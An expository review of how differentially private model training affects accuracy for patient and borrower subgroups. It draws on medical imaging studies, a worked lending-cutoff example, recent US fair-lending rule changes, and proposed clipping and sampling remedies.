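Diagnostic performance fell least for patients under 30, although they supplied less than 3% of the training images. At the strict privacy budget, it fell most for patients in their seventies, who supplied the most images. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that young patients' X-rays are easier to read. Older patients more often have several illnesses at once or a pacemaker that covers part of a lung, and they find it harder to hold the right position.

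The study concludes that private training largely does not amplify discrimination by age or sex. The figures for sex support this. Women supplied about a third of the images, and the model performed slightly better on them than on men, with and without privacy. The result for age depends on the measure. By accuracy, the measure the study relies on, patients over 80 were 2.7 points worse off without privacy and 1.6 points worse off at $\varepsilon=0.29$. By AUROC, the gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew from 3.5 points without privacy to 4.2 at $\varepsilon=7.89$ and 5.2 at $\varepsilon=0.29$. This increase is modest, but it affects the oldest patients, for whom the model was already least reliable.

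Losses also varied by diagnosis. At $\varepsilon=7.89$ the model lost 3.8 points on congestion (fluid backing up in the lungs' blood vessels) and 1.6 on fluid around the right lung. The test set happens to hold exactly 3,275 images of each condition, and because patients were divided at random, the training set should have similar numbers of each too. The number of examples therefore can't explain why one loss was more than twice the other. Congestion was already one of the hardest diagnoses for the non-private model.

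Across all eight diagnoses, the correlation between a diagnosis's number of examples and its loss was only 0.06. Diagnoses that were harder without privacy tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.44. With only eight diagnoses, a correlation of 0.44 could easily arise by chance, and one of 0.06 is compatible with a strong true relationship in either direction. The matched pair of diagnoses is more persuasive evidence than either correlation.

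The privacy guarantee applies to individual images, and the average patient in the collection has more than four. By the simple rule for combining records, a quoted $\varepsilon$ of 7.89 becomes about 32 for a patient with four images, and 0.29 becomes about 1.2. Only the stricter model offers a typical patient strong formal protection, and it lost 6.6 points of AUROC, compared with 2.3 for the looser model.

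### A small set of CT scans

The 2024 study also examines pancreatic cancer detection in abdominal CT scans, using a much smaller dataset of 1,625 patients in Munich. Each patient contributed only one scan, so here the privacy guarantee covers the patient. The researchers trained on 975 scans, without pretraining, and repeated each training run three times.

At $\varepsilon=8$ the private models nearly matched the non-private ones, with an AUROC of 99.3% against 99.7%. Under stricter privacy, AUROC fell to 95.6% at $\varepsilon=1.06$ and 86.8% at $\varepsilon=0.29$. The models performed worse on women than on men throughout. The study reports no trend in the accuracy gap between them, but the AUROC gap grew from 1.0 point without privacy to 1.6 at $\varepsilon=8$ and 3.2 at $\varepsilon=1.06$. This increase is suggestive at best, because the test set included only 127 women.

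The CT experiment may be closer to ordinary medical products than the large X-ray study is. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that most AI algorithms approved by the US Food and Drug Administration were trained on fewer than 1,000 cases. With so few cases, a strict privacy budget lowers performance far more than it does with a large dataset.

### Three starting points for a private model

Pretraining might explain why the Aachen X-ray model worked when the earlier one failed. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The role of self-supervised pretraining in differentially private medical image analysis*, tested its effect directly, with 805,603 chest X-rays from six collections. They trained a network of 49 million weights with DP-SGD from three starting points:

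- ImageNet, the labelled collection of everyday photographs.
- DINOv3, a set of weights that Meta produced by training on photographs without labels.
- MIMIC-CXR, with 170,153 training X-rays labelled for the five categories that the private models would later predict.

The categories were four conditions, including pneumonia and an enlarged heart, and "no finding". The table shows average AUROC at budgets below $\varepsilon=1$.

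| Test collection | Non-private | ImageNet start | DINOv3 start | Chest X-ray start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 92.8 | 71.4 | 79.5 | 89.4 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 77.7 | 61.0 | 63.1 | 74.4 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 89.5 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 83.9 |
| CheXpert (US) | 82.3 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 77.1 |
| UKA-CXR (Aachen) | 88.8 | 74.1 | 79.1 | 84.4 |

Pretraining on chest X-rays cut the performance loss from 14–21 points to 3–6. The choice of pretraining data mattered more than the privacy budget. On VinDr-CXR, the model pretrained on chest X-rays performed better at $\varepsilon<1$ than the model pretrained on ImageNet did at budgets up to $\varepsilon=10$, where the ImageNet model's AUROC was 76.1%.

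Pretraining helps because it leaves the model less to learn from noisy gradients. A model that can already recognise pneumonia makes smaller errors on the private images, so its gradients are smaller and clipping removes less. In the 2024 study, pretraining seemed to help under-represented groups most, which fits this explanation because clipping often shortens their gradients most.

More private data also narrowed the gap between private and non-private models, contrary to the conclusion of Suriyakumar and colleagues. The DINOv3 model at $\varepsilon<1$ was 19.7 points worse than a non-private model when both were trained on a tenth of the PadChest training images, and 13.9 points worse when both were trained on all 88,480.

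Pooling data from different hospitals was less useful. When the researchers trained one model on all five collections, the non-private version improved slightly or stayed level on every test set. The private version pretrained on chest X-rays, at $\varepsilon<1$, got one to three points worse on four of the five. This is probably because the pooled images were more varied, so each batch, still 128 images on average, contained fewer similar ones.

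That batch size also makes the ImageNet results less conclusive. Berrada and colleagues also pretrained their models on everyday photographs but used very large batches, and their private X-ray models had gaps between groups similar to those of non-private ones. Better settings might therefore have improved some of the ImageNet models. The 2026 study gives only one non-private result for each collection, rather than one for each starting point, so its comparisons may mix the effect of privacy with that of pretraining.

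### Age gaps on five X-ray collections

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also compared patients under 40, between 40 and 70, and over 70. The table shows the largest difference in AUROC between any two of these groups, in points. The columns for private models give the range across three privacy budgets, which run from below 1 to just under 10.

| Test collection | Non-private | ImageNet start | DINOv3 start | Chest X-ray start |
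|---|---|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR | 1.6 | 6.0–12.2 | 6.0–7.9 | 1.1–2.5 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 5.3 | 4.3–4.8 | 6.5–7.7 | 4.0–5.9 |
| PadChest | 3.3 | 7.0–7.4 | 8.2–9.4 | 3.8–4.6 |
| CheXpert | 5.1 | 6.6–7.3 | 4.3–5.6 | 6.6–6.9 |
| UKA-CXR | 4.0 | 2.3–3.7 | 2.5–3.5 | 3.5–3.7 |

The most striking result came from VinDr-CXR, where the age gap was 1.6 points without differential privacy. With it, the gap rose to as much as 12.2 points in models pretrained on ImageNet but never exceeded 2.5 in models pretrained on chest X-rays. In a repeat of the experiment with a smaller network, the gap was between 8.7 and 11.4 points with ImageNet pretraining and about 4.5 with chest X-ray pretraining.

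However, only 69 of the 3,000 VinDr-CXR test images show patients over 70. Three of these show atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and four show fluid around a lung, yet each condition counts for a fifth of the group's average AUROC. By a standard approximation, the margin of error for that average is about ten points either way. The gap was also 12.2 points at the loosest privacy budget but 6.0 at the strictest, the reverse of what one would expect if noise were the cause. The youngest group may include many patients of unknown age, since it contains 2,681 of the 3,000 images, although the collection records sex for only 1,254.

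PadChest is much better evidence because its test set has 3,748 images of patients under 40 and 7,503 of patients over 70. On PadChest, the chest X-ray starting point again kept the age gap close to its non-private level, while the other two starting points at least doubled it. The remaining collections do not follow this pattern. On ChestX-ray14, the ImageNet models had smaller age gaps than the non-private model, and on UKA-CXR every private model did. The study's statement that age gaps in AUROC increased under privacy for all three starting points is therefore too general. On CheXpert, the DINOv3 models had smaller gaps than the models with the chest X-ray starting point, but they were seven or eight points worse overall, so a hospital would have little reason to prefer them.

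### A sensitivity gap that was not there before

The study makes a stronger claim about sensitivity, that differential privacy can amplify existing age gaps but does not create new ones. If this were true, a hospital could check its non-private model for gaps and know where differential privacy might widen them.

The study's own results contradict this claim. On PadChest, the age gap in sensitivity was 0.1 points without privacy. For private models initialized with DINOv3 weights, it was 14.3 points at the strictest privacy budget and 19.5 at the loosest. On ChestX-ray14, the gap was 1.4 points without privacy and up to 15.6 for private models initialized with ImageNet weights. The test groups are large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain these gaps.

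The PadChest sensitivity gap of 0.1 could hide existing imbalances between age groups. The researchers averaged sensitivity over the five categories before comparing ages, so a model that missed more pneumonia in one age group and more enlarged hearts in another could appear to have no gap. The non-private model did have an age gap of 3.3 points in AUROC. If the sensitivity figure does hide imbalances, the claim could still hold, but a gap near zero would not show that a model is safe.

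The type of error that differed between groups depended on the model's starting weights. With DINOv3 on PadChest, false-positive rates differed by less than three points between age groups, so the disparity was mostly in missed cases. With ImageNet weights, the sensitivity gap was at most 5.1 points, but the false-positive gap reached 16.7 points, compared with 6.4 without privacy. With chest X-ray weights, the sensitivity gap stayed below one point and the false-positive gap was between 8.9 and 9.8 points, so a hospital that checked only for missed disease would see almost no disparity.

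Two details of the method make the sensitivity figures harder to interpret, though neither affects the AUROC results. One of the five categories is "no finding", and missing it means a false alarm about a healthy person. The researchers also chose each decision threshold using the test images, which a clinic cannot do with future patients.

Differences in AUROC between the sexes were small, at most 4.3 points. The analysis covers only sex and age, although self-reported race is available for the CheXpert patients. The best medical evidence therefore does not show whether pretraining protects Black patients from a larger loss in performance.

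### The patients in the pretraining data

Pretraining on chest X-rays also creates a privacy risk that the quoted $\varepsilon$ does not cover. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues pretrained on MIMIC-CXR without noise, so the guarantee covers patients in the five later collections but not the Boston patients whose X-rays made the model accurate. The researchers acknowledge that their approach assumes a large public dataset whose privacy issues have already been addressed. MIMIC-CXR has no patient names, and researchers must sign an agreement to use it, but neither measure limits what someone could learn about patients from the finished model.

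Knolle and colleagues demonstrated the risk in practice by attacking a freely available model trained on MIMIC-CXR, using one other ready-made model as a reference and no specialised hardware. The attack separated MIMIC-CXR images from CheXpert images with an AUROC of 65%. Because the two sets came from different hospitals, part of that success may reflect hospital differences rather than memorisation of individual patients.

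The 2026 study also does not show how much training on the private images improved the model, which had already learned all five categories from MIMIC-CXR. The study's tables don't include the pretrained model's results on each collection before further training, which are needed to measure the contribution of private training. If the pretrained model already came close to 89% on VinDr-CXR, the hospital could use it without training on its own patients' data.

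Rare diseases and less common kinds of scan may not have a large public dataset to start from. DINOv3 or a similar model would then be the realistic choice, and in this study using DINOv3 lowered AUROC by 10 to 15 points at strict privacy budgets.

### Who gains most from protection

These losses have to be weighed against the risk of leaving patients unprotected. An audit by Knolle and colleagues, published in *Nature* in June 2026, found that Black and Medicaid patients were overrepresented among the most exposed emergency records, but the disparity was far greater for some medically unusual patients.

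The researchers used a set of 360,159 mammograms to train models to judge breast density, and gave the models no information about tumours. Images with findings suspicious of cancer were still almost 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of images as in the whole set, and images of extremely dense breasts were more than eight times as common.

Across the datasets, the groups most over-represented among exposed records usually made up less than 20% of the data. Over-representation was only weakly to moderately linked to group size, so size is again just part of the explanation. Exposure also depended heavily on model size. On a set of skin photographs, the smallest network exposed no one to near-perfect attacks, while a much larger and more accurate one exposed about one person in ten, counting each photograph as a different person.

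Private training reduced the risk for everyone in these tests. Knolle and colleagues conclude that full protection requires a privacy guarantee for each patient rather than each record. The X-ray results from Aachen were obtained without such a guarantee, so how much it would reduce accuracy there is unknown.

Suriyakumar and colleagues oppose giving unusual patients weaker privacy in exchange for better predictions. They give the example of Black mothers in the US, who die in childbirth at three times the rate of white mothers, and argue that it would be unethical to choose between a model that might reveal a past abortion and one that gives them worse care. Knolle and colleagues fear a vicious circle in which minority patients lose trust in medical AI and contribute less data, making the models less accurate for them.

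Nobody can yet properly weigh the harm from exposure against the harm from lost accuracy for a particular group. The evidence on exposure covers sex, race and insurance, but the two X-ray studies that measured accuracy at several privacy budgets covered only sex and age.

### How often researchers check, and clinical use

Most medical studies of private training do not look at subgroups. In Mohammadi and colleagues' review of work published up to March 2025, only five of 74 studies examined fairness under differential privacy. All five considered age and sex, but only one, on chest CT scans, considered race. None examined combinations such as older women. The count is incomplete, since it omits the study by Suriyakumar and colleagues, but a few additions would hardly change the proportion.

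The studies also overlap in authorship and data. Soroosh Tayebi Arasteh is the first author of three of the five studies and of the 2026 pretraining study, and co-wrote the review. Both of the large X-ray studies described here use the Aachen X-rays. The results are therefore not fully independent, though this is no reason to doubt them.

X-rays may be a favourable case for private training. Mohammadi and colleagues report that private training lowered accuracy in recognising speech disorders from 99.1% to 88.3% at $\varepsilon=0.9$ and affected some age groups more than others. For skin images, accuracy fell from 69% to 43% at $\varepsilon=3$. These datasets were smaller and more varied than the X-ray collections.

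This literature reports no clinical model in use that was trained with differential privacy. The 2024 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues states that most, if not all, machine-learning models then in use had no formal privacy protection, and the 2026 pretraining study still describes adoption in medical imaging as limited. A hospital or company could be using such a model without having disclosed it. The published evidence consists of tests on stored records, in which no doctor acted on a differentially private model's mistake.

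## Evidence and consequences in lending

There is much less evidence about private training in lending than in medicine. Researchers have trained private models on credit records, but none of the results below compares error rates by race between a private model and a matching non-private one. They therefore can't show how many more creditworthy minority applicants a lender would refuse if it used a private model. A simple calculation shows how such refusals could happen and why checking the model's calibration would miss them. US law also protects those applicants less than it used to, because in 2026 the federal consumer-credit regulator stopped recognising claims based only on a lending practice's effects.

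### Private models trained on credit records

Tran and colleagues came closest to a direct test with their experiments on loan-default data. But they mostly compared groups by sex or age, and they measured excessive risk, not loan refusals.

In *Differential Privacy for Credit Risk Model* (2021), Akkinepally and Sharma of the consultancy Synechron tested whether private models could predict a bank's total losses. They tested a commercial platform for private analysis on about 39,000 loans from LendingClub, an online lender. For each loan, they multiplied the probability of default by the amount owed at default and the share the lender would not recover, then added up the results. Over eight runs, actual losses were on average 17% higher than the ordinary models predicted and 19% higher than the private models predicted. The private models' errors varied more, from 4% to 28%, compared with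 12% to 25% for the ordinary models.

These results reveal little about individual borrowers. If a model overestimates one group's losses by $100,000 and underestimates another's by the same amount, the errors cancel out in the total. The paper reports no results by group and no privacy budget, and it compares predictions with outcomes on the loans used to train the models.

*Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2024) reports results by sex for credit-card customers in Taiwan. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh trained simple classifiers with DP-SGD, then changed some of the predictions at random so that the resulting classifier flagged men and women at nearly the same rate. At $\varepsilon=3$, it was 78.4% accurate and the two rates differed by 0.9 percentage points. At $\varepsilon=9$, it was 79.0% accurate and the rates differed by 0.6 points.

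About 22% of the customers in that dataset defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be right about 78% of the time, and its gap between men and women would be zero. The private classifiers were barely more accurate than that. The main results also include neither accuracy for each sex nor a non-private baseline, so they don't show whether privacy reduced accuracy more for women than for men.

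Other work on credit data asks different questions:

- *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) used 30,000 credit records to compare how exposed each sex remains to privacy attacks, rather than how often the model is wrong about them.
- *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024) used data on 1,000 German loan applicants. Local differential privacy randomises each person's data before anyone collects it, so it works quite differently from DP-SGD. The results by gender were unstable.
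- *A Comprehensive Sustainable Framework for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) considered privacy and group disparity together on 139,202 loan records. Its fairest model was 74.5% accurate with no measurable disparity, but that figure alone can't show what privacy changed.

All these experiments used stored datasets, and none tested a model that a lender was using to decide applications. A lender could be using private training without having announced it. Banks are interested in the subject. Cresswell and the other researchers who studied gradient direction were at Layer 6 AI, a laboratory owned by Canada's TD Bank, but none of the experiments described earlier used credit records.

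### Why income data are a poor substitute

Many papers on private training discuss lending but run their experiments on Adult, an income dataset that *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) traces to the 1994 US census. Income matters to a lender, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a borrower will repay.

Adult also lacks the information that lenders rely on most, such as past repayments and existing debts. It does include sex, race and marital status, which researchers often use as model inputs, although US law forbids lenders to discriminate on any of the three. Results from a private model that predicts income from marital status are weak evidence about one that must predict repayment from a credit file.

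The Adult census data also records an income for everyone in it, whereas a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If the lender wrongly refuses a group's good applicants, its next training set won't show that they would have repaid. Tests on Adult don't capture this feedback.

Mortgage data would be better because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US lenders to disclose applications, including the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. These records show whether the lender approved the loan but not whether the borrower repaid, so a model trained on them alone learns to imitate past decisions, including any discrimination. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) links them to loan records from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages from lenders, so the combined data contain credit scores, repayment and race. Researchers could use these data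 to train private and non-private models and compare their errors by race, although the data still exclude everyone whose application was refused.

### Credit scores that say less about some applicants

The best evidence of how a less informative model could affect a group comes from research unrelated to differential privacy. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied US credit scores and found that the scores predict default less precisely for disadvantaged groups, including minority applicants. The "noise" in the title comes from thin credit files. A file with one old credit card gives a scoring model much less information than a file with a mortgage, two car loans and ten years of payments.

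Blattner and Nelson tested whether better models could solve the problem. They built several, from a simple statistical formula to large collections of decision trees, and their baseline models predicted default about as well as a commercial credit score. Using more flexible models or training a separate model for each group had virtually no effect on the difference in precision between groups. Even a formula with only 20 variables showed similar differences, which suggests that the missing information was never in the files.

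Private training can lose information even when an applicant's file is full, because clipping and noise stop the model from learning what some of the file's contents mean. This loss may be easier to repair than a thin file, since more training data or better settings can recover some of it, while no training method can recover a payment history that doesn't exist. Noise could also add to the errors caused by thin files. Applicants with thin files tend to get middling scores, and according to Tran and colleagues' analysis, noise harms a group more when the model is unsure about its members.

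### How a cutoff turns lost information into refusals

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) describes a common way for lenders to turn scores into decisions. A model estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, and the lender approves everyone above a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.90, 85% of a group's applicants would repay, and the group's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The cutoff is one standard deviation above the average, so the lender approves about 16% of the group.

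Now suppose a private model has learned less about this group, and its scores have a standard deviation of only 0.02. The scores still average 0.85, but the cutoff is now two and a half standard deviations above the average, so the lender approves about 0.6% of the applicants, even though their chances of repaying haven't changed.

Models trained with and without differential privacy can both be perfectly calibrated and still lead to different loan decisions. If the non-private model scores two applicants at 0.92 and 0.78, a private model that can't tell them apart gives both 0.85, which is correct on average for people like them. With an approval cutoff between 0.85 and 0.92, the first applicant loses the loan under the private model, even though neither model is overconfident or biased against the group. A lender that checked only calibration would find nothing wrong, and the reasons it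 must give a refused applicant need not mention privacy.

The effect reverses when the group's average is above the cutoff. The table shows the same two sets of scores at the original lender and at a second lender with a cutoff of 0.80, per 1,000 applicants.

| Cutoff | Standard deviation of scores | Approved | Refused but would repay | Approved but would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 159 | 703 | 12 |
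| 0.90 | 0.02 | 6 | 844 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 841 | 123 | 114 |
| 0.80 | 0.02 | 994 | 5 | 149 |

With the less informative model, the stricter lender refuses 141 more people who would have repaid. The more lenient lender approves nearly everyone. That helps 118 good borrowers, but 35 more people receive loans and then default, which damages their credit records and perhaps leads some to lose their homes.

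Accuracy would be misleading here. At the lenient lender it rises from 76% to 85% with the less informative model, because the lender then approves everyone and 85% of them repay. But a cutoff of 0.80 makes sense only if one default costs as much as the lender earns from four repaid loans, and at that ratio the extra defaults cost more than the extra good loans earn. Both lenders would earn less with the less informative model, so they have some reason to look for the lost information, though they may not notice the drop in earnings if the group is a small part of their business.

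If differential privacy narrows the spread of scores for a minority but not for the majority, and 85% of each group would repay, the stricter lender would approve 16% of the majority and 0.6% of the minority.

The calculation assumes that private training pulls a group's scores towards their average and leaves them calibrated. This is plausible because clipping and noise weaken the signals that distinguish unusual borrowers, but the credit studies above did not test it. Noise in the weights could also scatter the scores at random, in which case some applicants would get loans by luck and the scores would no longer be calibrated.

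### Disparate-impact claims after the 2026 rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in all types of credit, and the Fair Housing Act forbids it in housing, including mortgages. A disparate-impact claim does not depend on what the lender intended, but it fails if the lender's practice has a good enough justification. Training every model privately, with the same clipping and noise for every record, would be the kind of neutral practice that such claims challenge.

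Regulation B, which implements ECOA, recognised disparate-impact claims from 1977 under the name "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes the regulation, removed the test in April 2026 and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise it. The change has an effective date of 21 July 2026, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

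In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB interprets the act (ECOA) as covering only intentional discrimination, based on its wording. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose wording refers to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA only forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics.

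Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change. Critics cited a Senate report from 1976, the year Congress extended ECOA to race, that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also noted that the Supreme Court has accepted claims based on effects under a section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The CFPB replies that related provisions of that act indicate that it allows such claims, and that ECOA has no similar provisions.

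The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does and two more have assumed so, though the agency says none of them analysed the wording closely. Courts have the final say on what a statute means, so a refused applicant can still bring a claim and ask a judge to reject the agency's reading.

On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court to stop the new rule's changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

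Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases themselves. An executive order of April 2025 made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and the Federal Trade Commission ended its enforcement in August 2026, according to Berry (2026) in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

A lender's legal risk now depends on what its loans are for and where it makes them. A mortgage lender can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. A credit-card company can face them under some state laws, and under ECOA if a court disagrees with the CFPB. Intentional discrimination remains illegal everywhere, including when a lender deliberately uses a neutral factor as a stand-in for race.

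### Whether privacy could justify a disparity

A lender facing a disparate-impact claim could answer that it used differential privacy to protect its customers. The Supreme Court has said that disparate-impact law targets practices "otherwise unjustified by a legitimate rationale". Protecting borrowers' records would very probably count as legitimate, because US law already requires financial companies to safeguard customer information. But that law does not require differential privacy, so the lender would have to defend its choice of method.

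Courts also consider available alternatives, and the lender would find it harder to show that no other practice could protect customers' privacy as well with less harm to the group. Demelius and colleagues tuned private models on re-arrest data and found that models with the same privacy budget can differ greatly in how they treat groups. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) reports that retraining the same kind of model, without changing its design, can produce substantially different disparities in outcomes. An applicant's lawyer could use such results to argue that the lender should have searched harder for a less harmful model, although a search that uses customers' records also reduces their privacy.

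A looser privacy budget would be a weaker alternative to propose. In *FAIRPLAI* (2025), the gap between groups' positive prediction rates on re-arrest data fell from 24 points at a strict budget to 7 at $\varepsilon=10$. But a lender could fairly reply that a looser budget gives its customers less privacy. The effect of privacy in the study also varied with the dataset and the characteristic defining the groups, so loosening the budget would not always help.

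These are inferences from the general legal test, not from a decided case about private training. Many applicants would struggle to reach the question of justification, because they would first have to show that private training caused the disparity. That requires a comparable non-private model, which only the lender could build. Outside mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so both sides would have to estimate it from clues such as surnames and addresses. These claims also usually concern approvals and loan terms, so they would be poorly suited to challenging a model that approves the right number of people from a group but chooses the wrong ones.

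## Training methods that try to remove the gap

Researchers have changed DP-SGD in several ways to help the groups that lose the most accuracy. Some changes work well in small experiments, but a group with few records still has a weak signal compared with the noise. A method can give that group more weight in each step, but this usually makes the model less accurate for the majority. Several methods also require data on each person's group, which many lenders are not allowed to ask for.

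### Separate clipping bounds for each group

Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, gave each group its own clipping bound. Their method, DPSGD-F, starts from a base bound $C_0$. In each batch it counts how many of each group's gradients are longer than $C_0$, adds noise to the counts and sets

$$C_k=C_0\left(1+\frac{p_k}{p}\right).$$

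Here $p_k$ is the share of group $k$'s gradients that are longer than $C_0$, and $p$ is the share for the whole batch. Groups with a larger share of long gradients therefore have those gradients shortened less. The noise has to be scaled to the largest bound. Counting the long gradients adds only about 0.01 to $\varepsilon$, but the method needs a group label for every training record.

The table shows how many points of accuracy each group lost compared with a non-private model. Dutch is a census dataset, and the column "weighted by size" shows results for a method that gives records from smaller groups more weight.

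| Data | Group | DP-SGD | Weighted by size | Separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digit 2 | 7.1 | 15.1 | 2.8 |
| MNIST | Digit 8 (rare) | 68.1 | 15.1 | 4.3 |
| Adult | Men (68%) | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Adult | Women (32%) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Dutch | Men (50%) | 15.3 | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| Dutch | Women (50%) | 4.7 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Dutch, fewer women | Men (75%) | 8.6 | 14.2 | 2.8 |
| Dutch, fewer women | Women (25%) | 24.0 | Gained 2.5 | 4.4 |

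Under ordinary DP-SGD, a minority doesn't always lose more accuracy than the majority. Men lost more than women on the Adult dataset, where men are the majority, and on the full Dutch dataset, where the groups are equal in size. Xu and colleagues attribute this to men's larger gradients. But when the researchers reduced women's share of the Dutch data to a quarter, women lost far more than men.

Separate clipping bounds reduced the losses in every row, including those of the majority. Since the method adds more noise than DP-SGD does at the base bound, this suggests that the DP-SGD baseline was poorly tuned. Raising the bound from 1 to 5 for every digit cut the loss on the 8 from 68.1 points to 11.0. Overall accuracy was then slightly higher than with separate bounds, though separate bounds still did clearly better on the 8. The learning rate stayed the same, so the larger bound also meant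 longer steps, and some of the improvement may just come from faster training.

Kulynych, Yang and colleagues had less success with the method in *What You See is What You Get* (2022), where they could not get good overall accuracy on photographs of faces and wildlife. The noisy counts may be a weak point, because in the digit experiment an average batch held two or three images of the digit 8, while the noise in each count had a standard deviation of 8.

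### Scaling every gradient by the same factor

*Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* proposes DPSGD-Global-Adapt, which needs no group labels. Clipping only the long gradients turns each training step towards the majority, so this method shrinks all gradients up to length $Z$ by the same factor, $C/Z$. $Z$ is meant to exceed nearly every gradient's length, and the method clips any longer gradient to length $C$. After each step, it uses a noisy count of very long gradients to adjust $Z$, raising it if there are many and lowering it if there are few.

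In the worked batch, with $C=1$ and $Z=10$, the majority's contribution falls from 125 to 12.5 and the minority's stays at 6. The minority's share of the total rises from 5% to 32%, the same as before clipping. Its contribution is no larger relative to the noise, but the majority's is much smaller.

| Training | Digit 2 | Digit 8 (rare) | Faces without glasses | Faces with glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
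| Non-private | 98.0% | 84.3% | 95.8% | 89.7% |
| DP-SGD | 89.0% | 26.3% | 86.5% | 74.0% |
| Separate bounds | 89.5% | 59.3% | 91.8% | 79.7% |
| Global-Adapt | 92.0% | 65.5% | 94.2% | 84.5% |

Global-Adapt was the most accurate private method for all four groups, at a nearly identical $\varepsilon$. Its accuracy on the rare digit was still 19 points below that of non-private training.

Global-Adapt is closer to ordinary DP-SGD than its description suggests. Multiplying gradients by $C/Z$ and clipping them at $Z$ gives exactly the same update as DP-SGD with a clipping bound of $Z$ and a learning rate $C/Z$ times as large. The new part is the rule for adjusting $Z$. In the image experiments, the DP-SGD baseline used a fixed bound of 1, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from that rule rather than from a larger bound. Demelius and colleagues later concluded that Global-Adapt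 is not a robust remedy across different training settings.

### Adaptive bounds that shrink too far

An adaptive bound can also harm the people it should help. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* shows this with a model that learns only an average. In its data, 60% of records are 0 and 40% are 1, so the right answer is 0.4. As the estimate nears 0, the majority's gradients become small and the bound shrinks to match them. Eventually every record moves the estimate by almost the same tiny amount. Six records move it towards 0 for every four that move it towards 1, so it settles at 0.

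The paper's remedy is a floor on the clipping bound. On two image datasets, the floor raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 points over adaptive clipping without one, and by 5 points over a well-tuned fixed bound. The test may be a little unfair to Global-Adapt, which tries to cover nearly all gradients, because the adaptive rule tested let half of them exceed 2.5 times the bound. A floor needs no group labels during training. It adds a setting to tune, though a fixed floor of 0.1 came close to the best results.

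Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, replaced the sharp cutoff with a smooth one. They multiplied each gradient $g$ by $\tanh(C/\lVert g\rVert)$, which keeps its length below $C$, and adapted $C$ during training. They tested the method at $\varepsilon=8$ on hospital notes, intensive-care records and Adult. The difference in loss between groups was smaller than under DP-SGD and ordinary adaptive clipping in seven of nine comparisons, and accuracy was never more than 1% below that of adaptive clipping.

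Smooth clipping hardly preserves the differences between long gradients, although the proposed explanation is that it does. With a bound of 1, the paper's example gradients of length 20 and 1,000 end up with lengths of 0.999 and 1.000. Smoothing without the adaptive bound also failed to reduce the gaps consistently.

The comparison with Global-Adapt on the Adult dataset shows why a smaller gap can be misleading. Soleymani and colleagues report a difference in loss of 0.168 between men and women with their method, against 0.21 with Global-Adapt. But their method had higher loss for both groups, at 0.364 against 0.18 for women and 0.532 against 0.39 for men, even though it had the looser privacy budget.

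### Oversampling and importance sampling

In training without privacy, a common way to reduce errors on a small group is to copy its records. Under DP-SGD, this makes the reported $\varepsilon$ wrong. Clipping limits each copy's gradient to length $C$, so a person with ten copies can change the sum of the gradients by $10C$, but the noise is only enough to hide a change of $C$. By the simple privacy bound for a group of records, the true $\varepsilon$ could be ten times as large as the reported one.

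A hospital could restore the privacy guarantee by adding ten times as much noise, but the minority's signal would then be no stronger relative to the noise than before, and the majority's would be much weaker. Giving the minority's records extra weight before clipping needs no extra noise, but clipping removes that weight from any gradient that already exceeded the clipping limit.

Kulynych and colleagues developed DP-IS-SGD, a version with correct privacy accounting. It changes how often each record enters a batch so that every group supplies the same number of records on average, and it leaves clipping unchanged. It needs group labels, and it calculates the privacy budget as if every record entered batches as often as records from the smallest group.

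Suppose a dataset has 100,000 records, 1,000 of them from a rare group, and an average batch holds 256. Balanced sampling raises the average number of rare records in a batch from about 2.6 to 128, so each rare record appears in 50 times as many batches. By a standard approximation, keeping the same privacy budget then requires raising the noise multiplier $\sigma$ from 0.8 to about 26. A group's highest possible signal-to-noise ratio is $k/\sigma$, where $k$ is the average number of its records in a batch. This ratio rises from 3.2 to about 5 for the rare group and falls from 317 to about 5 for everyone else.

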